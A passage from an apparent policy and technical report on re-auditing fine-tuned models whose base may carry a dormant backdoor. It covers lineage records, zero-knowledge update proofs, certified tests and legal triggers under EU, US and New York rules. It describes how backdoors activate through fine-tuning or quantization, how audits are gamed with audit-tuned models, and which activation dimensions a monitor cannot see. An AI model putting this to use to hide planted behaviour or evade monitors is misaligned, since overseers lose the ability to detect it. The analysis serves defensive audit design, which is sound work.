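A bill of materials could still help the hospital report its own changes. The G7 elements include the date of the system's latest update, and updates include new software components as well as new models. If the hospital sent the auditor a new bill after every change, the auditor would learn about the March training and the September replacement without anyone having to decide whether they were important enough to mention.

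### Attested training logs

A publisher can also produce evidence of the training itself, and Erfan and colleagues describe several systems for this. During training, AIBoMGen creates a signed bill of materials containing hashes of the datasets and a record of the computing environment. Atlas, Laminator and AICert also rely on special hardware that can sign a statement about what it ran, so the publisher cannot simply write a false log afterwards.

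If the hardware and the log are sound, they establish a relation of the form

W = Train(D, s),

where W is the finished set of weights, D the training data and s the settings, including any random numbers that the log covers. An auditor can then be confident that the publisher did not edit the weights by hand after training. This is much stronger than a signature. The random numbers matter, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that for some networks a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by departing from the agreed procedure only there.

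The log identifies D by a hash, from which nobody can work out the contents, so it does not establish that D is harmless. If the publisher keeps its data confidential, the hospital's auditor can confirm that the publisher used a particular dataset but not what was in it. The hash would help in a later investigation, because the publisher could not pass off a cleaned-up dataset as the original.

The hospital could also keep an attested log of its own training in March. The log would show that the hospital ran ordinary fine-tuning on untampered discharge letters, with the settings it declared. If the January file contained a dormant backdoor that this training activated, the log would accurately record the steps that activated it without revealing the backdoor.

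### Which models descend from which

A lineage record links each model to the one it was made from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it was made by training another model's weights further, quantizing them or merging them with others, so a model that only shares another's design doesn't count. This is the right definition for tracing a backdoor planted in particular weights.

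Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of models derived from one another. But Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that fewer than 30% of the models there have a parent listed. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a missing link is smaller than the share with no parent listed, though nobody knows by how much. Listing a parent is optional, and the site has no way to check what uploaders enter.

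Similarity between models is a poor substitute for a record of their origin. Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions and listed traits and found that two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover the direction from the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it assign higher probabilities to that task's examples, and models made from it inherit the increase. For two models f and m and a set of examples from task τ, they calculate

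δ(f → m) = average of (Sₘ − S_f),

where S is a model's average log probability per token on an example. If the January model scores −2.0 on discharge letters and the April model −1.5, δ is +0.5 from January to April and −0.5 the other way. Between a true parent and its child, δ should be large for one task and close to zero for all the others. Between a grandparent and its grandchild, it should be large for two. The method turns these patterns into a score for every possible link and chooses the tree with the highest total.

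Ogawa and colleagues tested a method that identifies a model's parent without reading the weights. On 25 small trees, it picked the right parent 74% of the time when the models were tested on their actual training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. The result is impressive for a method that doesn't use the weights, but about one link in four is still wrong. The method also requires every model in the tree and a list of every task used for fine-tuning. An investigator could use it to find candidate parents, but should confirm each one by other means before accusing anyone of hiding a model's origin.

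Models can inherit more than weights from earlier models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 ways in which one model, dataset or website can influence a later model. For example, a developer might use an older model to write training text, to filter it, or to rate a new model's answers. The paper documents 2,778 such dependencies for 15 families of models, some of them nine steps back. The map for one family, OLMo 3, has 681 components.

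Some flaws pass from one model to another through generated text. Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's technical report that the developer had accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements generated by Claude 3, which the new model then repeated. This doesn't show that a dormant backdoor would spread in the same way, since the older model's text would first have to contain some trace of it. Anyone tracing a backdoor should check models that inherited the weights before those with only indirect links.

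### Recalling the descendants of a bad model

Suppose an investigator proves in June that the hospital's January file contains a dormant backdoor. The investigator can easily use the file's hash to find exact copies, including those in systems that keep LoRA additions in a separate file. But merging the additions or retraining every weight changes the hash, so finding models altered in those ways requires lineage records.

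Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) ran such a search in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for problems other than the backdoors discussed here. For example, many of the files could run malicious code when loaded. Using the declared parents, they found that 136 of the flagged models had a total of 419 fine-tuned descendants. Only 43 of those descendants carried a warning of their own.

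The missing warnings do not prove that the other 376 are dangerous. One flagged model had 24 fine-tuned versions, and the owners of four had switched to a safer file format that cannot carry hidden code. Switching would fix a loading problem but would not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the new file contains the same numbers. In a recall for a dormant backdoor, all 24 owners would have to test or replace their models.

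When records are incomplete, a recall misses a larger share of models with each generation. If owners declared half of all links between models and their parents, independently of one another, a search would find half of a bad model's children, a quarter of its grandchildren and an eighth of the next generation. An undeclared link hides every model below it, even if all the later owners filled in their records correctly.

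Few users seem likely to notice a problem on their own. Nguyen and colleagues found references to the flagged models in 5,040 public software projects. The recurring code patterns they extracted included no step that verified where a model came from.

A public search would not find the hospital, because it never published its April model, and the publisher of the January file may not know who downloaded it. The hospital will only learn of a warning if it keeps its own record of the base model's name and hash and regularly compares them with published warnings. This takes very little work and is probably the most useful step on this list for an organisation that fine-tunes models privately. If the warning includes the trigger, the hospital can test its April model within minutes.

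### Proofs that an update stayed within limits

A lineage record may state that one model came from another, but not how much the model has changed. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, April 2026) proposes a way to prove that an update stayed within agreed limits while keeping the weights secret. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

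Both parties begin with commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides the weights but prevents their owner from replacing them later. If W₀ is the base and W\* the fine-tuned model, the change is Δ = W\* − W₀. The owner can prove that each matrix in Δ satisfies one of three limits:

- Size: the square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most ε.
- Rank: Δ is the product of two thin matrices with at most r columns and r rows, as in LoRA.
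- Sparsity: at most k of the numbers have changed.

To prove the rank limit, the owner encodes the matrices as polynomials and commits to the thin factors. The verifier picks a random point and checks whether both sides of the claimed equation agree there. Two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point, so for matrices of up to 4,096 rows and columns, a false claim would pass with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

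Shang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using LoRA with a rank of 8. The complete proof took about six minutes to produce and a hundredth of a second to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the change in the weights. When they lowered the permitted rank to 4, the check rejected every layer that LoRA had modified. These timings come from a prototype that simulates one of the cryptographic components, so a finished system might be slower or faster.

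The size proof adds up all the changes in an update with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and accepts the update if every total is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the size limit. But by their formula, the threshold is about 4.4 times the limit. Totals for these updates would typically be around 1.5 times the limit, so the proof should reject only about 13% of them. Auditors should probably not rely on it until somebody explains the discrepancy.

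A proof can be short only if the update is limited in some way. Shang and colleagues show that when an update has no such limit, a proof that doesn't depend on assumptions about computing power must grow in proportion to the number of weights. A hash is much shorter, but it cannot show whether a change was a rank-8 update or something else.

These proofs assume that the base model is trustworthy but the fine-tuner may not be. They would suit the clinic that bought a model from a vendor, since a vendor who promised a small LoRA update could not secretly make a larger one. They don't suit the hospital, which did its own fine-tuning and suspects the base model.

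A permitted update can still activate a dormant backdoor. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues activated one with a LoRA update, which by construction satisfies any rank limit at or above the LoRA rank. In the visual-prompt experiments by Yang, Wen and colleagues, the backdoors worked with no change to the model's weights (Δ = 0), which would satisfy any limit on the size, rank or sparsity of an update.

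In principle, a strict enough size limit could prevent activation. If a model's output can move by at most L for each unit of change in its weights, then for every input x

‖f(x; W\*) − f(x; W₀)‖ ≤ Lε.

If Lε were too small to change any answer, the trigger would still do nothing after the update. But the same bound applies to discharge letters, so the hospital's model could not learn to answer those differently either. Any limit that allows useful training may therefore also allow the update to activate the backdoor.

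### Certified tests and data known in advance

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can also certify test results. A company commits to its model and proves that the committed model reaches, say, 95% accuracy on an auditor's data. Later it can prove to each customer that an answer came from the same model. For hosted models, this would show whether the audited model is the one in use.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found a serious gap in such schemes. The proof covers only the test data that the auditor used. If the company sees that data before it commits to a model, it can prepare one that does well on those cases and badly on others. Their example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% in the audit and less than 30% on new cases from the same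 source, even though the cryptography was unbroken and every statement in the proof was true.

Requiring proof of correct training does not rule out a misleading model, because the company can choose training data that produces one through an honest training run. Luck and colleagues also showed that such data can pass standard statistical tests for whether the training and audit data came from the same source. A similar manipulation undermined a certificate that training had protected people's privacy, and in that case the company needed no advance knowledge of any test data.

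Of the nine published schemes they then examined, three were vulnerable and three resisted this kind of manipulation. The other three were not described in enough detail to be sure, but they would be vulnerable if they used public test data, as they appear to. Ordinary audits that rely on public benchmarks have the same weakness, whether or not they use cryptography.

The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases, which must be independent of both the model and its training data. Even a small test then works well. A model that is right 30% of the time has about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of getting at least 99 out of 100 fresh cases right. The auditor cannot safely reuse the cases once the company has learned them, so a model that changes every month needs a new test set every month.

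This protects the hospital against a publisher that prepares for the test, but a January model with a dormant backdoor would still pass, even if all the test cases were new. The April version needs a separate commitment and a separate test.

### Certificates that depend on a monitor

In *ServeGuard* (September 2026), Dahlem and Vieira certify a narrower property of LoRA additions from outside suppliers. Some operators monitor a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The monitors that the paper considers first calculate Mx, where x is the activity as a list of numbers and M is a fixed, public matrix. Any change δ to x for which Mδ = 0 is invisible to the monitor, however it processes the result. For a monitor of one part of GPT-2's attention, 640 of the 768 dimensions are invisible.

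Honest LoRA additions use these invisible dimensions too, so their use is not a sign of tampering. Dahlem and Vieira therefore ask suppliers to build additions that cannot use them. In the usual update BA, the matrix A determines which parts of the internal activity the addition responds to. The supplier must construct it as

A = CM

for some matrix C. Then BAδ = BCMδ = 0, and the addition ignores everything that the monitor cannot see.

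Suppose the activity consists of three numbers and the monitor reads only the first two. An addition with A = (2, 1, 0) qualifies because it doesn't use the third number, but one with A = (2, 1, 5) cannot qualify for any choice of C.

The supplier proves this relation without revealing A or C. Producing a proof for one layer took 6 to 48 seconds, and checking it took at most about a third of a second. In trials on a model with half a billion parameters, additions made under the restriction kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

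The certificate covers only what the addition contributes. If V₀ is the corresponding matrix in the base model, the combined response to an invisible change is

(V₀ + BA)δ = V₀δ,

which is whatever the base would have done by itself. Dahlem and Vieira treat the base as public and trusted, so a backdoor that came with it is outside the guarantee. An addition could also carry a backdoor that the monitor is able to see, in which case the operator still depends on the monitor to recognise it. Whether the monitor watches the right things in the first place is an assumption that the proof does not test.

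The certificate also applies to specific files. Dahlem and Vieira include a check that the server accepts only the certified addition when it loads the model, but they exclude servers that an attacker controls.

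## When rules require a model to be audited again

The hospital's auditor can tell from its records that the model changed in March. As of late 2026, whether anyone must then audit the model again depends on the legal rule. Some rules set a date for the next audit. Under others, it depends on how much the model has changed, or on whether a regulator approved the change beforehand. The table lists each rule as if it applied to the hospital.

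| Rule | What sets off new duties | Would the March training do so? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A year has passed since the last audit | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Perhaps |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | A modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute | No |
| US Food and Drug Administration, change control plans | A change outside the authorised plan | Not if the plan includes it |

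### A new audit every year

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. Facchini explains that the result then serves as regulatory evidence for up to a year. This time limit is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check the date of the report, and employers know in advance which audits they will have to pay for. But the limit stays the same even if the model changes after the audit.

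Suppose that updates arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per month. The chance that t months pass without one is

e^(−λt).

If a model is updated every two months on average, λ is 0.5 per month, and the chance that a six-month-old audit still describes the model is e^(−3), or about 5%. If audits are t months apart, the latest audit is up to date for an average of (1 − e^(−λt))/(λt) of the time.

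| Time between audits | Chance that the audit still describes the model at the end | Average share of the time that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 61% | 79% |
| 3 months | 22% | 52% |
| 6 months | 5% | 32% |
| 12 months | 0.25% | 17% |

To have an up-to-date audit 90% of the time, the hospital would need a new one about every 13 days, or 28 a year, although the model would change only six times in that year.

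These figures are based on the assumption that every update invalidates the audit, which is too pessimistic for some properties. If only one update in ten affected the audited property, a yearly audit would still have a 55% chance of being accurate at the end of the year. Facchini found that the models' preference for founders from elite universities lasted through a year of changes and replacements, so an annual audit might describe the direction of such a bias quite well. An annual audit is much less reliable for a dormant backdoor, because a single update can take the behaviour from absent to fully working.

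Under a yearly rule, the hospital's February audit would remain valid until the following February. The March version would go into use and be replaced in September without anyone auditing it. A yearly audit is still a reasonable backstop because, unlike every other trigger in this section, it takes place even if nobody noticed or reported a change.

### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

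The EU's AI Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, including some used in medical devices, hiring and education. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", whether the modified system goes to new customers or stays with the organisation already using it.

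CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains the definition in Article 3(23). CERRE is a think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does one of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
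- It changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Suppose the hospital's model also sorts referrals into urgent and routine, and that this makes it a high-risk system. The March training doesn't change the model's purpose, so it is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance with the requirements. These include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a backdoor that starts working in March surely affects at least one of them. The training would therefore be a substantial modification and require a new assessment. That assessment might find the backdoor, but the hospital would not know it was required without finding the backdoor first.

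*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. If a new operating system is enough to require an assessment, retraining a base model that nobody can vouch for should be too. However, a recital only guides the interpretation of the law and creates no duty of its own.

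CERRE discusses several unclear cases involving an AI system that ranks job applicants. In one, the company periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how its accuracy differs between groups. In another, staff change the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. In a third, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. All three changes could alter the risks, and CERRE does not think the definition settles any of these cases. The first is close to what the hospital did in March, and the third is close to what it did in September.

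As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. CERRE suggests that they list changes that do and don't count, as existing guidance on medical devices does. It also points to draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, under which software updates are judged by whether they introduce new ways to attack the product. For backdoors, that is a better test than whether accuracy has changed, but the owner of a model with a dormant backdoor would still need some reason to think the update had introduced a new way to attack it.

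A new assessment may also involve neither an outside body nor a full set of new tests. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, from education to law enforcement, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE applies here, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. This is sensible for a machine with a new handle, but after fine-tuning the hospital can reliably tell which behaviours stayed the same only by testing them.

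### New dates and a new right to technical access

These rules are not yet pressing for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The amendment rewrote the part of Article 43 that deals with products but not the rule on substantial modifications.

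It also changed the rules for modifying another company's high-risk system. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

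Technical access is the most useful of the three for an auditor who suspects that the base model has a backdoor. A provider won't disclose a backdoor that it doesn't know about or wants to hide, but access for testing might let the auditor examine things that never left the provider's premises. The text leaves open whether this access extends to earlier checkpoints, which could serve as a reference.

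### One third of the original compute

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as large language models, separately from the systems built with them. Providers of these models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the European Commission (2025) proposes that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

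A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it should use a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

The hospital's training would come nowhere near this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. Suppose the model has 3 billion weights and the hospital trains it for 500 steps, each on 64 letters of 500 tokens. D is then 16 million and C about 2.9 × 10¹⁷, while a third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²². The hospital would have to continue for some 58 million steps to reach the threshold. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred.

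Quantization, which can also activate planted behaviour, requires no training at all.

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to an audit either. Someone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model would have to document only the modification and the data used for it. Someone who modifies a model with systemic risk would also have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, because the Commission regards everything the developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess those risks continuously, but no particular amount of retraining triggers a new assessment.

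I think the threshold is defensible for its purpose, which is to decide who does the paperwork. A much lower one would turn thousands of small organisations into providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. The danger is that an organisation treats being below the threshold as evidence that its model has not changed in any way that matters. A high-risk system also remains subject to the test for substantial modifications, however little compute an update took.

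### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have tried a different approach. Instead of reviewing every later change separately, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), from a law firm, describes the first final guidance, of December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three things:

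1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. The methods for developing, validating and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make each planned change without a new application. Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts referrals. The plan might allow the company to retrain the tool every quarter on recent referrals. The company could release the new version only if it gets at least 90% of a fixed set of cases right and its accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point for any group of patients.

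If a model has a dormant backdoor, any of these approved updates could activate it. The regulator would have agreed in advance not to audit the model again after that update, even though there would be new behavior to find. A fixed plan also makes the training easier for an attacker to predict, though this probably helps the attacker little if the base model is already advertised for medical use.

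The plan does make the manufacturer validate each new version, but only on the measures the plan specifies. In the example above, a retrained model that gave unsafe advice could pass, because the plan checks only how well it sorts referrals. If the plan also required safety tests after each retraining, the manufacturer would very likely notice an increase as large as those that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The FDA could ask for these tests when it reviews the plan, before any retraining, but no plan can include a test for a trigger phrase that nobody knows.

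The EU has a similar exemption. Article 43(4) excludes changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic, which doesn't fit a training run that hospital staff start by hand. But the definition of a substantial modification leaves out any change foreseen or planned in the original assessment, so the hospital could probably have exempted the March training by including it in February's documents.

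This gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly, and CERRE notes that they have a strategic choice. A broader plan takes more work at the start but means fewer new assessments later. Changes that go beyond the original risk assessment still lose the exemption. An assessor presumably could not evaluate a plan that said only "we may retrain the model".

Another of CERRE's examples shows that a planned update to one system can make another perform worse. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the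 alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. None of the systems, judged individually, has undergone a substantial modification.

### A new audit after every change

Facchini proposes auditing a model whenever it changes instead of on a fixed schedule. A model that changes six times a year would need six audits. The model in use would always have a current audit if the operator kept the old version running until each audit was finished. If the operator switched immediately and each audit took two weeks, the model in use could lack a current audit for up to twelve weeks a year.

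The obvious objection to repeated audits is their cost. A hospital that retrains its model every month would need twelve audits a year. If each were as thorough as the first, the hospital might well stop retraining or stop reporting that it had retrained, and some improvements would then reach patients late or not at all. The auditor can reduce the cost by matching the amount of work to the change, but new weights would still need a full set of behavioural tests. The allowance for statistical error also has to cover the whole series of audits, which makes each one somewhat larger.

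Customers of a hosted model can respond only to updates they hear about, and Facchini found no contract that guarantees notice of them. Suppose the auditor learns of half the updates and audits the model immediately after each of those. The latest audit then describes the current model only if the auditor heard about the most recent update, which is true half the time. With six updates a year, this takes three audits. Auditing every three months, without any notice from the provider, would take four and work about as well.

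Facchini therefore pairs the proposal with duties for providers to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable, and state in every response which version produced it. Such a version record is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall report that one host, Replicate, already identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can later confirm that the files are identical.

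Notice of a model change also has to come early enough to be useful. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model in its documentation, but not in its commercial terms. Under its policy, Together AI may give as little as three days' notice before it redirects requests to another model, and few auditors could do much in that time. In Facchini's reading, the AI Act sets no notice period for changes to the model behind a high-risk system, even though the company offering that system must monitor it throughout its life.

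Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, such as all the successive models from one provider, because evidence about a shared property still applies when one model replaces another. This would work for a shared bias but not for a planted backdoor, which is specific to a single model.

A duty to re-audit after changes is much easier to follow for an organisation that runs the model on its own machines. The hospital knows about the March training because its own staff did it. It would only need a rule that every training run, quantization or new LoRA file counts as a change, however small it seems.

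### Different triggers for different changes

Abraham and Bucknall try to avoid a full audit after every change. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in which requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | A full new evaluation |
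| Drift | A measurable change in behaviour across a large set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or similar parts | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The numerical thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations, and someone would have to choose real ones. The proposal's main advantage is that most changes would lead to a log entry or a document rather than an audit.

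Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the triggers, which would raise compliance costs, expose providers to more audits and reduce their freedom to adjust a product quietly. Abraham and Bucknall answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though they don't suggest that AI carries the same risks.

A harder problem is that providers who know which prompts a test uses can game it by keeping the model's behaviour steady on those prompts while it changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this more difficult but not impossible. Outsiders also need permission to test, and several providers' terms restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for people who benchmark in good faith for research or oversight.

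If fine-tuning activates a dormant backdoor that produces unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests, the change in refusals should set off the capability trigger, and a full evaluation would follow. If the activated behaviour needs a secret phrase, neither the benchmarks nor the refusal tests would detect it. The March training might well set off the drift trigger, because a model that has learned to write discharge letters behaves differently on many prompts, but that would only require the hospital to update its documents.

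The component trigger lists the parts of a system around the model but not the model's weights. The proposal leaves changes in weights to the capability and drift triggers, which both depend on measured behaviour. A training run that activated a backdoor and barely altered anything else could therefore avoid all three triggers. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap with little effort, since comparing hashes reveals any change to the files. The component trigger would still only produce a log entry, but an auditor could act on it.

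The proposal is for hosted models, where one company controls the service. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models for later work because the people who download them may change them substantially. The proposal therefore doesn't cover the hospital, the kind of user for whom a dormant backdoor matters most.

### Evaluators with standing access

A developer could have an outside evaluator work inside the company continuously, with access similar to that of its staff, instead of deciding when an auditor should return. Regulators station examiners inside large banks in much the same way. The developer and the evaluator would have to agree on what the evaluator may examine and whether the company can redact or delay the published reports.

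An evaluator inside the company could learn of an update while the developer is still preparing it, which removes much of the problem of notifying evaluators. With enough access, they could also ask what data went into the new checkpoint, compare it with earlier ones and test it before customers receive it. An outside auditor who gets a finished model can do very little of this. The inside evaluator is also in the best position to check whether the developer's own fine-tuning might activate a dormant backdoor in an older checkpoint.

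Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers and whom banks cannot choose, these evaluators would depend on agreements with the companies they evaluate. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them, a familiar worry about bank examiners too. An evaluator whose agreement covers only dangerous abilities may have no reason to look for planted behaviour. The arrangement would also need scarce experts. A handful of large developers could host them, but the thousands of organisations that fine-tune models could not.

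An evaluator inside the company that published the January model might have caught a dishonest employee before the release, but would not have known what the hospital did in March.

### What the new audit has to test

If the base model might contain a dormant backdoor, a new audit has to test the fine-tuned model itself and cannot reuse the base model's results, even for behaviour unrelated to the training data. A regulator could write this into any of the rules above. For example, a yearly audit could lapse when the weights change, and a change control plan could require safety tests on every retrained version.

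The auditor should test the model exactly as staff will use it, with the same standing instructions and filters. If the hospital keeps its LoRA additions in a separate file, the auditor should test them together with the base model. If the hospital quantizes the model before deploying it, the auditor should test the quantized version. The auditor should also record the hash of every file so that the hospital can later show which combination passed.

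The auditor should repeat all of February's safety tests as well as testing the task, because a model can write excellent discharge letters and still answer harmful requests that it refused in February. A trusted model given the same training can again serve as a comparison. If anyone has published or reported a suspected trigger for this base model, the auditor should try it now, even if it did nothing in February. These tests would probably still miss an unknown trigger.

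These tests belong between the training and the first day of use. If the hospital can afford only one audit, it should move that audit from February to the end of March. The price would be about the same, but the hospital would risk wasting a training run on a base model that an earlier audit might have rejected.
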